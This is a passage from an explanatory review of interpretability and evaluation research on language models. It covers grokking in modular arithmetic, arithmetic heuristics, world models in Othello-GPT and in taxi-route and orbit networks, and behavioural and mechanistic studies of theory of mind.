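cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

A similar identity gives the sine. For each possible answer c, the network then computes the cosine of the angle between a + b and c, which is 1 if c is correct and less than 1 otherwise.

With a single slow rotation, the neighbouring answer 8 would score 0.998, too close to 1 for a reliable choice. The network instead uses five faster rotations, in which one step on the clock turns the pointer 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as far. Leaving aside small differences in how much each rotation counts, the score for c is

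score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

For 100 + 20, three of the possible answers score as follows:

| Rotation k | Answer 7 | Answer 8 | Answer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

Answer 15 scores almost as high as 7 on two of the rotations, but on k = 35 it points nearly the opposite way. Only the correct answer scores 1 on all five.

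To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's output. Without the five rotations, the network did no better than chance. With only the five rotations, its loss was 70% lower than with the full output.

The change was also more gradual than it looked from the test scores. The network memorised the training sums during the first 1,400 passes, then built up the rotation method until about pass 9,400, while its scores barely moved. Its accuracy on unseen sums jumped only after that, as it lost the stored answers.

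The network lost its stored answers even though it had room for them. Its dimensions imply about 226,000 parameters, which could store roughly 800,000 bits at 3.6 bits each, and the answers to the training sums take only 26,000. The cause appears to be weight decay, a training setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step and so works against solutions with large parameters. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks did not grok. The stored answers already gave a low log loss on the training sums, so a low loss was not enough to produce the rule.

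*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that grokking also becomes slower and harder when the training set contains a smaller share of the possible sums. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found similar rotations in a different kind of network, one that generates images of the answers.

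The finished network has learned to do sums on this clock, since it correctly answers nearly 9,000 that were not in its training data. But it can't do anything else, and its makers trained it only on these sums.

### Many partial rules

Language models learn arithmetic from text that is mostly about other things. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". To find which components were involved, they ran a model on one prompt, replaced a single component's activity with its activity on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and checked whether the answer shifted.

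In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to give correct answers for any one of the four basic operations. A neuron is a single unit of the network whose activity depends on the input. The researchers matched 91% of these roughly 3,200 neurons to simple patterns in the numbers. One neuron was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to features of one number, such as whether it was even.

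No single neuron of this kind determines the answer. Suppose one raises the scores of results between 150 and 180, and another raises the scores of results ending in 8. Both raise the scores of 158, 168 and 178, so other neurons have to distinguish among these three. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection of neurons a "bag of heuristics".

They tested this by switching off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on sums that fitted the type, and by less on other sums. Several types contribute to each answer, so accuracy didn't fall to zero. Llama's mistakes were also consistent with the account. At least as many neurons applied to the sums it got wrong as to those it got right, but they supported the correct answer less strongly.

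Copies of Pythia published from different stages of training show that its heuristics built up gradually, starting with the earliest copy that could do arithmetic well, and were not replaced by a rule. When the researchers switched off 25 relevant neurons per layer, accuracy fell almost to zero at every stage, so the model had no other method that worked without them.

Nikankin and colleagues chose the categories of heuristic themselves, and they acknowledge that people may impose their own concepts on a network. The four models also treat a number such as 226 as one token, so their input lacks the separate digits that the school method needs. A model with one token per digit might work differently.

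### Two routes to 95

The method in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, looks more organised. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a more readable approximation of the model from 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable pattern. They traced which features led to each answer. For 36 + 59, two groups of features worked in parallel.

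One group of features estimated the size of the sum. Features for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" led to one for "a sum near 92". The other group worked out the last digit exactly, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Combining the two results gives the exact answer as long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum.

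The last-digit step is a lookup table, much like the one children memorise. The school method also uses this table, but it gets the tens by carrying, whereas the model gets them from the estimate.

The model also used the same table in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where it had to predict the year of publication. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active, and when the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. A list of memorised sums would not affect the predicted year of a reference, so the stored table is part of a more general ability.

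The model could not describe its own method. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, as taught in school. It had presumably learned that explanation from people's written explanations of addition. A model's correct explanation of the textbook rule is therefore poor evidence that it uses that rule.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their technique gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they present are the successful ones. They confirmed the main steps by changing features in the original model, but the model's method could still include parts they missed.

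In April 2026, *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* concluded that researchers still lacked a unified account of how language models do arithmetic, because some studies find loose heuristics and others find structured, digit-by-digit mechanisms. These results may be closer than they look, because the range of a sum and its last digit are both patterns that would count as heuristics in Nikankin and colleagues' scheme, and together they can give an exact answer. The reliability of such a method depends on how well its parts compensate for each other's errors. None of these experiments asked the models to write out their working, which can break a long sum into easy ones.

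### The board inside Othello-GPT

Similarly, a network trained on text about a world could store common sequences, rely on shortcuts, or keep a world model, meaning a representation of the situation the text describes and the rules by which that situation changes.

Board games make this easy to test because researchers know the exact state of the board after every move. In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on a 64-square board. A move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs that earlier moves may have flipped several times.

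Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The training data listed only the squares played, without the board or the rules. The network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Because the training moves were random, it learned which moves are legal but nothing about how to win.

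A network could in principle predict legal moves by memorising games. To test this, Li and colleagues picked one of Black's four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained a new network on the rest. The new network still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained a probe, a small second network, to read the state of each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity. At best it misread 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misread about 25% on an untrained network, so a probe could not easily work out the board from the list of moves alone.

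A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. To test whether Othello-GPT used its representation of the board, Li and colleagues changed its internal activity until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, leaving the list of moves unchanged. The network's predictions then followed the altered board, even for positions that no actual game had reached at that point, which is strong evidence that it was not just continuing familiar sequences.

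Later work both supports and complicates this finding. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board. However, Nikankin and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of Othello-GPT that found many separate heuristics behind its legal moves. A network can represent the board accurately and still compute it using separate heuristics rather than one general procedure for flipping discs.

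### Good directions from a bad map

Predicting legal moves is also a weaker test than it seems. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random, without using any information about the position, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

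Their main experiment used directions between the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. The street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "east". They trained separate networks on shortest routes, routes that were shortest under varying traffic, and random walks.

All three networks seemed to have learned the city's street layout. Nearly every next turn they predicted was possible, and a probe identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and destination.

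Vafa and colleagues then used two stricter tests. The first compared two routes that lead to the same intersection on the way to the same destination. A network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both routes, because the same streets are available from there. The second compared routes that lead to different situations, where the network should recognise the continuations that are possible in one but not the other. They also tested detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones and checking whether it still reached the destination.

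| Training routes | Next turn possible | Same place recognised | Different places told apart | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest in varying traffic | 100% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Detours at only 1% of turns cut the first network's success rate from 99% to 69%. When the researchers reconstructed a map from the random-walk network's routes, it contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Copying mistakes don't explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to correct routes, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

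The training data accounts for part of the failure. Shortest routes include no examples of recovering from a wrong turn, so a network can predict them without learning much about the streets they don't use. The random walks covered many more situations, and the network trained on them handled detours far better, completing 97% of its routes even when half the turns were random. But it also had about 40 times as much text as the network trained on shortest routes, and many more parameters, so the kind of route may not be the only reason for the difference.

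The same-place test is also strict. It counts a turn as accepted if the network gives it a probability above 1%, so the network fails if a turn is just above 1% after one route and just below it after another. Some of the 50% failure rate for random walks could reflect small differences in probability that would rarely affect a journey.

The training data also mattered for Othello. A network trained on random games did well on both of the stricter tests, while one trained on championship games did badly. The random games were more varied, and there were far more of them.

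Vafa and colleagues also found this problem in general language models, so it isn't confined to small networks trained on one kind of data. They tested eight models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues completely settled the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually gave different answers for the two sets about which further statements were allowed, and it scored only 21% on the equivalent of the same-place test. The highest score was 53%, from Qwen 1.5 110B. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may score differently.

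### Orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which let him predict their positions without a deeper rule. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also covers falling objects and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits learns something like Kepler's description or Newton's law.

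They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network of 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. The researchers then trained it further on a small sample of gravitational forces. Newton's law makes the force between a planet and its sun

F = G m1 m2 / r²

where m1 and m2 are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had used this law to predict orbits, it should have needed only a few examples of forces to predict the rest.

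It predicted them poorly. The researchers searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and found five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m1)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

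That comparison gave the other model an advantage. A planet's own mass affects the force on it but has almost no effect on its path, so the network could learn little about that mass from positions. Still, if the network had learned Newton's law, the force should have fallen with the square of the distance, and it didn't in any of the five formulas.

The training data did not require Newton's law either. They left out the pull between planets, so each planet followed a simple orbit round its sun, and Kepler's geometry predicts positions in such orbits as well as Newton's law does. When data cover only one consequence of a deeper explanation, a shorter description of the data need not be that explanation.

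The researchers found a similar pattern in Othello. When they trained networks further to reproduce the whole board, the boards often had errors, but the legal moves were frequently the same as on the correct board. The networks had kept enough of the board to predict the next move. This fits Conklin and colleagues' account of lossy compression, in which a model loses information that doesn't help prediction.

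Network design also matters. In a much simpler world, where a marker moved left and right along a line of five positions, networks were scored from 0 to 1 on whether they treated sequences alike when they ended in the same position. The transformer, the design behind most language models, scored 0.48, while an LSTM, an older design that updates a running memory with each token, scored 0.78. Vafa and colleagues also cite work from 2023 in which a network recovered Newton's law from orbital data after researchers adapted its design to the problem.

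The orbit network's failure shows that near-perfect prediction doesn't prove that a network has found the underlying law. The network is small and was trained only on orbits, so a large language model might not fail in the same way. *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026) described the reason for the failure as still unclear and tried to find it.

### Tests that separate the three

Between a lookup table and a general rule there are many partial solutions. Claude 3.5 Haiku combines a small table with an estimate, and the random-walk network can find its way round detours with a map that is partly wrong. An ordinary test score seldom distinguishes these solutions from a rule, but other tests can, because each kind of solution should produce different results:

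| Test | Stored cases | Shortcuts | General rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave a whole class of cases out of training | Fails on that class | Passes where the shortcuts still apply | Passes |
| Reach the same situation in two ways | Treats them as unrelated | Often treats them differently | Treats them alike |
| Force an unusual step, such as a detour | Fails at once | Gets worse as unusual steps add up | Carries on correctly |
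| Set a new task that depends on the same rule | Gains nothing | Gives answers that change with the sample | Learns from a few examples |
| Switch off part of the mechanism | Loses particular answers | Loses some accuracy on one type of case | Fails on all cases |

The last test requires access to the network's internals, and its results are the hardest to interpret because a network may contain several methods at once. For thousands of passes, the clock network held both stored answers and a rule, and its answers to the training sums did not show the change.

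A network can also pass one test and fail another. Othello-GPT handled openings left out of its training games, although its legal moves may come from many separate heuristics. The random-walk network told different places apart almost perfectly but failed to recognise the same place half the time. Calling either network a lookup table or a rule would hide where it is likely to fail, which is the most useful information about it.

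## Theory of mind: what the behavioural tests show

A story about people is harder to keep track of than an Othello board, because each character may have a different idea of where things are. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use them to predict behaviour. Since 2023, researchers have argued over whether language models have this ability, at first relying mostly on tests that psychologists designed for children.

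### The false-belief task

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the false-belief task in 1983 to find out when children understand that other people can be wrong. In one recent version, David stores some wine in the garage, takes a drink from the fridge and goes out to buy snacks. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. The test question is where David thinks the wine is when he comes back for it.

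The right answer is the garage, because David believes the wine is there. A child who answers "the fridge" has reported where it actually is. Children generally start to pass the test between the ages of four and six.

On its own, though, the story is a weak test, because someone who always names the first hiding place will pass without considering what David knows. A good test needs a second version in which David watches Marta move the wine, so that his belief is true and the right answer is the fridge. This control matters even more for language models, because their training text probably includes many copies of the task, and a model could learn that such stories usually end with a character looking in the wrong place.

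### An early dispute

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review the early debate. In Michal Kosinski's 2023 paper "Theory of mind may have spontaneously emerged in large language models", GPT-4 solved about as many of 40 false-belief tasks as six-year-old children do. To rule out memorised answers, Kosinski had an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write all 40 tasks from scratch.

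Tomer Ullman replied the same year with small changes to the tasks. In one standard story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, believes the label. GPT-3.5 had passed this version, but when Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, it still answered as if she believed the label. He concluded that such models probably do not have theory of mind.

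In 2024, Strachan and colleagues compared models with people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and outperformed them on irony and other non-literal language. But the tests came from earlier publications, so GPT-4 had probably seen many of them in training. When Chen and colleagues wrote a new set of questions, GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people on every task.

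The models' errors on Ullman's examples have another explanation. Pi and colleagues found in 2025 that many of them came from missing the physical consequences of a change. When they spelled out that a transparent bag lets the character see what is in it, the models corrected many of their answers. A person who had never come across clear plastic might make the same mistake and still understand beliefs.

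### Testing the statistical account

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, asked how much the statistics of text could explain people's success on these tasks. They tested 41 open-weight models on 12 stories like the one about David, each in 16 versions, for 192 passages in all. The versions differed in whether the character saw the object move, how the last sentence was worded, which place the story mentioned first, and which it mentioned last. Every passage mentioned each place twice, so a model couldn't succeed by choosing the one mentioned more often.

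The researchers gave each model a passage ending in "David thinks the wine is in the" and compared the probabilities of the two possible next words:

log odds = log p(garage) − log p(fridge)

A positive value means the model favours the garage. If the model is sensitive to what David knows, the value should be higher when he was away than when he watched the move. This was true of 14 of the 41 models, after correcting for the number of tests.

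Sensitivity in this sense is a low standard, because the odds only have to shift in the right direction. To count as accurate, a model must also give the right place the higher probability. By that measure the models averaged 56.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The best, versions of OLMo 2 13B, reached 74.5%. People scored 82.7% in an earlier study of 613 participants, who each completed one passage.

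Trott and colleagues then tried to predict each person's answer from a model's log odds, the wording of the passage and the order in which it mentioned the places. They compared this with a second prediction that also used whether the character had seen the move. This extra information would not improve the prediction if the log odds already captured its effect on people's answers. It improved the prediction for all 41 models, so no model's log odds fully accounted for the effect of the character's knowledge.

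The word probabilities did account for one human bias. People were more likely to name the original hiding place after "David thinks the wine is in the" than after "David looks for the wine in the". Most of the models had the same bias, and the human effect was almost exactly in the middle of the models' range. Trott and colleagues suggest that writers often use "thinks" when a belief is doubtful or false, which a model could learn from how the word is used. But a reader may have to keep track of the whole situation to work out what David knows.

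The models in the main test were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and larger ones generally did better. Seven further models, with up to 72 billion parameters, were all sensitive to the character's knowledge, but their accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 73.4%, and they did not fully account for the human effect either. The study did not include the leading commercial models.

The results therefore show what these models' probabilities can explain, and a better text predictor might explain more. Even a perfect match would not settle whether a model has theory of mind. As with the page of sums, the probabilities don't show how the model arrived at them.

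### Three criteria for a theory

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, start from the word "theory". In their view, someone with a theory of mind uses one set of principles about how beliefs and desires cause actions, both to predict behaviour and to explain it. They derive three criteria:

- Coherence means combining beliefs, desires and costs in a systematic way to predict what someone will do.
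- Abstractness means applying the same principles to situations that differ only on the surface.
- Consistency means that the beliefs and desires inferred from an action would also lead one to predict that action.

A theory could meet the last two criteria and still be wrong about people, so a model could pass without reasoning like a human.

In November 2024, the researchers tested GPT-4o, which had been released that May. In their first set of problems, a character called Jason stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each one holds. He likes at least one of the two fruits. The question is which container he will open.

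He has a reason to walk to the basket only if he thinks the basket holds something he likes and the box doesn't. This is true of 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and tastes, so the expected answer is the box about 85% of the time. GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with a rule that took account of beliefs, desires and distance, and less well with simpler rules, including one that always chose the box. GPT-4o therefore seemed to meet the coherence criterion.

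The second set of problems has the same logic but a different setting. The character is at a foreign film festival where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Each is an action film, a romance or both, and the character has beliefs about their genres. Every fruit problem has a matching film problem, so a model that applied the same principles to both should give matching answers.

GPT-4o's answers in the two settings often didn't match. Its predictions of actions had a correlation of 0.48 between the settings, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.78 when it had to infer the character's beliefs from an action, but only 0.18 when it had to infer desires and 0.39 when it had to infer both.

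The two settings are equivalent only if a person's preferences always outweigh the walk or the wait. Someone who mildly dislikes romances might still choose one that starts now over a long wait for an action film, even if he would happily walk 50 steps for an orange. Muchovej and colleagues don't report how well people's own answers correlate across the two settings, so it is unclear how far below 1 a good reasoner's correlation might be. Still, the difference between the settings is a less convincing explanation for a correlation as low as 0.18.

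Their third study tested consistency within each setting. Suppose Jason believes that the box holds apples and the basket oranges, and he walks to the basket. If GPT-4o infers that he dislikes apples, then it should also predict that someone with that dislike and those beliefs will walk to the basket. The researchers checked this in two ways. The stricter one used Bayes' rule, which leads from predictions of actions back to the mental states behind them:

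P(mental state | action) ∝ P(action | mental state) × P(mental state)

Researchers used GPT-4o's own predictions of actions to calculate which mental state it should infer, and compared this with the one it did infer. A more lenient check required only that GPT-4o predict the original action when the inferred mental state was put back into the problem.

On both checks and in both settings, GPT-4o fell short of the near-perfect agreement that Muchovej and colleagues expected. This counts against the idea that it had a separate working theory for each kind of situation. They go further and call its predictions and inferences unrelated, but imperfect agreement alone doesn't show that.

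They expect other language models to fail in similar ways, partly because of Vafa and colleagues' results on street maps. But they tested only GPT-4o, which, unlike later models, does not write out its reasoning before it answers.

### Altered stories and reasoning models

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) revisits Ullman's criticism by testing newer models: GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 mini, and Claude with and without its reasoning mode. All got full marks on a standard false-belief story. This proves little, because the models sometimes recognised the story as a test, writing remarks such as "this is a classic example of a false belief test".

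The researchers therefore wrote eight new stories based on Ullman's changes. They report scores for seven of them, with two questions about each. In five of the seven, the change was one of these:

- the character can see into the container
- he can't read the sign
- a friend has told him what is really inside
- he wrote the misleading label himself
- someone phones to tell him about the move

Claude scored 10 out of 10 on these stories with reasoning and 7 without. Grok 3 mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 9, and GPT-5 scored 8.5. So these changes no longer reliably make the models fail, though ten questions are too few to rank them.

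Nearly all the models failed the other two stories. In one, Adu puts a flower in a transparent bag of water, and Lin moves it to an aquarium while Adu is out. In the other, Adu leaves the flower on a chest and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. In both cases, Adu should see the flower as soon as he comes back into the room. GPT-5 got half marks for the aquarium story, and every other score on the two stories was zero. In its reasoning about the chest story, Claude described the problem as a classic false-belief task and concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

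De Haan and colleagues think these stories are hard because the reader has to picture the scene. The results also fit Pi and colleagues' explanation. The models mostly got the see-through box story right, and it states that "you can see what is inside", whereas the reader has to infer this in the aquarium story. But the failures may be partly due to wording, because both stories the models failed end with the statement that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, which makes the false-belief answer more tempting. It would help to know how people answer these two stories.

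The researchers also reanalysed published scores on ParaphrasedToMi, a reworded set of questions about where characters think objects are, and found a problem that averaging the scores would hide. "Effort" is a setting for how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
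| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

With more reasoning, o3-mini's score on false-belief questions rose from 62.5% to 99.5%, but its score on true-belief questions fell by the same amount, so its average didn't change. A program that always assumed the character was mistaken would produce an extreme version of this pattern. Reasoning doesn't always have this effect. The larger model o1 improved on true beliefs with more reasoning, though even its best score there was below 50%. Both models would have scored nearly perfectly on a benchmark with only false-belief questions.

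De Haan and colleagues credit the reasoning models with greater robustness, meaning they find the right answer more reliably when the wording or the story changes. They don't think that training by reward gave the models a new way of reasoning about minds. In one of their examples, Jake puts toys in a box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without its reasoning mode, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself and pointed out that he had just put the toys there, so it could apparently solve the problem despite its first answer.

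This evidence is indirect, because Claude with its reasoning switched off has still been through reward training. Robustness also matters, because a capacity should explain success in unfamiliar cases as well as familiar ones. A model that handles more kinds of altered story has therefore come closer to having a capacity, even if each step of its reasoning was possible before.

### Producing a belief in someone else

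Answering questions about a finished story is easier than deliberately giving someone a belief. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave models the harder task. One goal in their instructions is for Olivia to end up in the cafeteria and the laptop in reception, with Olivia believing that the laptop is in the break room. The player can move people and objects but can't talk to anyone. The solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and only then move the laptop to reception.

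The researchers made 600 tasks of this kind, of which 440 involved at least one false belief. Some required several beliefs at once, or a belief about another character's belief. They also gave the models a question-and-answer version of each task, with a story in which the goals had already been met. To pass this version, a model had to answer every question about the story correctly. These are the results for the false-belief tasks, calculated from the published counts and comparisons:

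| | Produced the beliefs | Answered the questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 77% |
| People | 55% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | under 1% | 10% |

GPT-5 was the only model to do better than people. Memorisation is unlikely to explain this, because the researchers generated the goals by combining simpler ones, and the player had to find a sequence of moves that met them all. The result also counters the criticism that models can only comment on familiar stories.

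The comparison with people is less reliable. The 40 participants were paid online volunteers who had passed two practice tasks, and more motivated or experienced people might well do better. The participants also used a drag-and-drop display, while the models worked in text. Slater and colleagues switched to the display after people did unexpectedly badly with text in a pilot.

The characters are also much simpler than real people. They go wherever the player sends them, and they believe only what they have seen. The test software tracks their beliefs by recording who was present at each event. So a short rule is enough to solve these tasks, and a model that had learned it would need to know very little else about people. In terms of compression, this makes belief tracking more like addition than like the names of capital cities. But the tasks don't test whether a model can recognise that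 someone is jealous, or is pretending not to have noticed something.

### Guessing how far an opponent thinks ahead

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used rock-paper-scissors to study how people form expectations about one another, with computer opponents of three levels. A level-0 opponent doesn't reason about the other player. A level-1 opponent expects level-0 play and tries to beat it, and a level-2 opponent expects level-1 play. The best strategy is to think exactly one level further than the opponent.

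GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three opponents. Its scores rose as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people's fell slightly. The researchers also estimated each player's level of reasoning by fitting a mathematical model to the sequence of choices. By this estimate, GPT-5 was usually one level above its opponent against all three, but people clearly managed this only against the simplest.

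People were at some disadvantage, however, because they had three seconds for each choice and faced the three opponents one after another, while each run of GPT-5 faced only one. The levels of reasoning are also inferred from the moves, and almost half of the rounds gave no clear estimate. Players who more often reasoned at the right level did not score significantly higher than others in their group. A player who was good at spotting patterns in a computer's moves could do well without thinking of the opponent as having beliefs.

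In a second game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-5's earnings did not differ significantly from people's. With ordinary instructions, GPT-4.1 earned much less than people, but it earned about the same as them when it had to predict the employer's choice before making its own.

Higher earnings don't prove that a model has understood its opponent, so this result may not be further evidence that models have an ability they don't always use. Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned far more with the same instruction, even though its predictions were right less often than chance. With ordinary instructions, DeepSeek's model and GPT-4.1 had shirked in nearly every round, so they may have earned more just by varying their choices.

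### Matching answers and sharing principles

Researchers disagree partly about what to measure. De Haan and colleagues explicitly treat acting as if one had a skill as equivalent to having it, so their evidence is how often and how reliably a model gets the right answer. Muchovej and colleagues want to know whether one set of principles produces the answers, a standard that a model could fail even if it met the first. Hu, Sosa and Ullman discuss what these tests measure in a 2025 article, "Re-evaluating theory of mind evaluation in large language models". Trott and colleagues warn that a task may measure one thing in people and another in a model if the model can solve it with a shortcut that people don't use.

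None of the newer studies repeated the tests that GPT-4o failed, but Slater and colleagues' results bear on two of the criteria. The results are fairly encouraging on abstractness. The researchers set every goal in five places, including a hospital, a hotel and a wedding reception. GPT-5's success rate on the false-belief tasks typically varied by about 4 percentage points between settings, compared with 2 for people. Slater and colleagues take such differences as a sign that models may rely more on associations between words, but chance alone could produce a variation of about 4 points with 88 tasks in each setting. GPT-5 varied more on the true-belief tasks, by about 10 points, compared with 4 for people. The five settings are also more alike than fruit and films, since all involve moving people and objects between rooms.

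The results are less encouraging for consistency between the two versions of each task. GPT-5 produced the required beliefs in 350 of the 440 false-belief tasks and answered all the questions correctly in 338. It passed both versions of 276 tasks, close to the 269 or so expected if success in one version were unrelated to success in the other. So whether GPT-5 could answer the questions about a task was almost no help in predicting whether it could carry out that task. If it used the same understanding of the characters in both versions, one might expect it to fail the same tasks in each. But random slips could also explain the weak relationship, as could other differences between the versions, such as the need to plan.

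The models in all these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. But a higher score on the same tasks would not show whether the answers come from one set of principles. Giving the fruit and film problems to both a current reasoning model and people would test this more directly.

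## Theory of mind: how a model computes what a character believes

A model could answer a question about what a character believes by word association, choosing the word that best fits the character's name and the objects mentioned nearby. Or it could follow a procedure that keeps track of who did what and who saw it. When a model's parameters are public, researchers can try to find out which method it uses by examining the calculation and changing it partway through.

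### Attention, the residual stream and swapping

A transformer processes text in a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which at first represents only the token. Each layer adds to this list, so later layers can use what earlier ones added.

Attention moves information between tokens. At each layer, the model computes a query from the current token's residual stream and a key from each earlier token's. When the query closely matches a key, the model copies information from that earlier token to the current one. Each layer has many attention heads, which do this in parallel.

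An interchange intervention tests what one part of the residual stream does. Researchers run the model on two texts, copy the numbers at one token and layer from the second run into the first, and let the first run continue. If the answer changes as their hypothesis predicts, they have causal evidence for it. Researchers got the same kind of evidence by altering Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board. Reading information with a probe provides only correlational evidence.

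### Tagging and looking back

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer chat model from Meta. In one of their stories, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. If the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, the answer is "coffee", but for the bottle it is "unknown", because she didn't see Bob fill it.

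According to their account, the model tags each character, object and drink by its order of appearance:

| Tag | Character | Object | Drink |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Bob | bottle | beer |
| Second | Carla | cup | coffee |

The model then copies the tags for "first character" and "first object" to the residual stream of the word "beer", which also holds the tag for "first drink". This binds Bob, the bottle and the beer, and the model binds Carla, the cup and the coffee in the same way. The model has not yet processed the question, so it helps to label the information in a way that suits many possible questions.

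When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their tags to the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Answer". Attention at the colon searches for the drink with matching tags, "coffee", but retrieves only its tag, "second drink". Another search uses that tag to find and retrieve the word "coffee". This is like looking up a book's shelf number in a catalogue and then going to the shelf. Prakash and colleagues call each search a lookback.

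They located the steps in these layers:

| Layers | Step |
|---|---|
| 20–34 | The names and objects carry their tags |
| 33–38 | The drinks carry the tags of their character and object |
| 34–52 | The colon carries the tag of the right drink |
| 52–56 | The model uses that tag to fetch the word |

### An answer that neither story gives

To test the last two steps, the researchers paired the story with another in which Carla first fills the cup with tea and Bob then fills the bottle with another new drink. The question is still what Carla believes the cup contains. The right answer is now "tea", the first drink, whereas in the original story it is "coffee", the second.

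Copying the colon's residual stream from the tea story into the original run after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories tested, so by then the residual stream contained the word itself. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 consistently made the model answer "beer".

Beer is not the right answer to either story, and the tea story doesn't mention it. But the result makes sense if the copied numbers encoded "first drink", because beer is the first drink in the original story. If the numbers at the colon had instead encoded associations with particular words, copying them should have shifted the answer towards "tea" or left it as "coffee".

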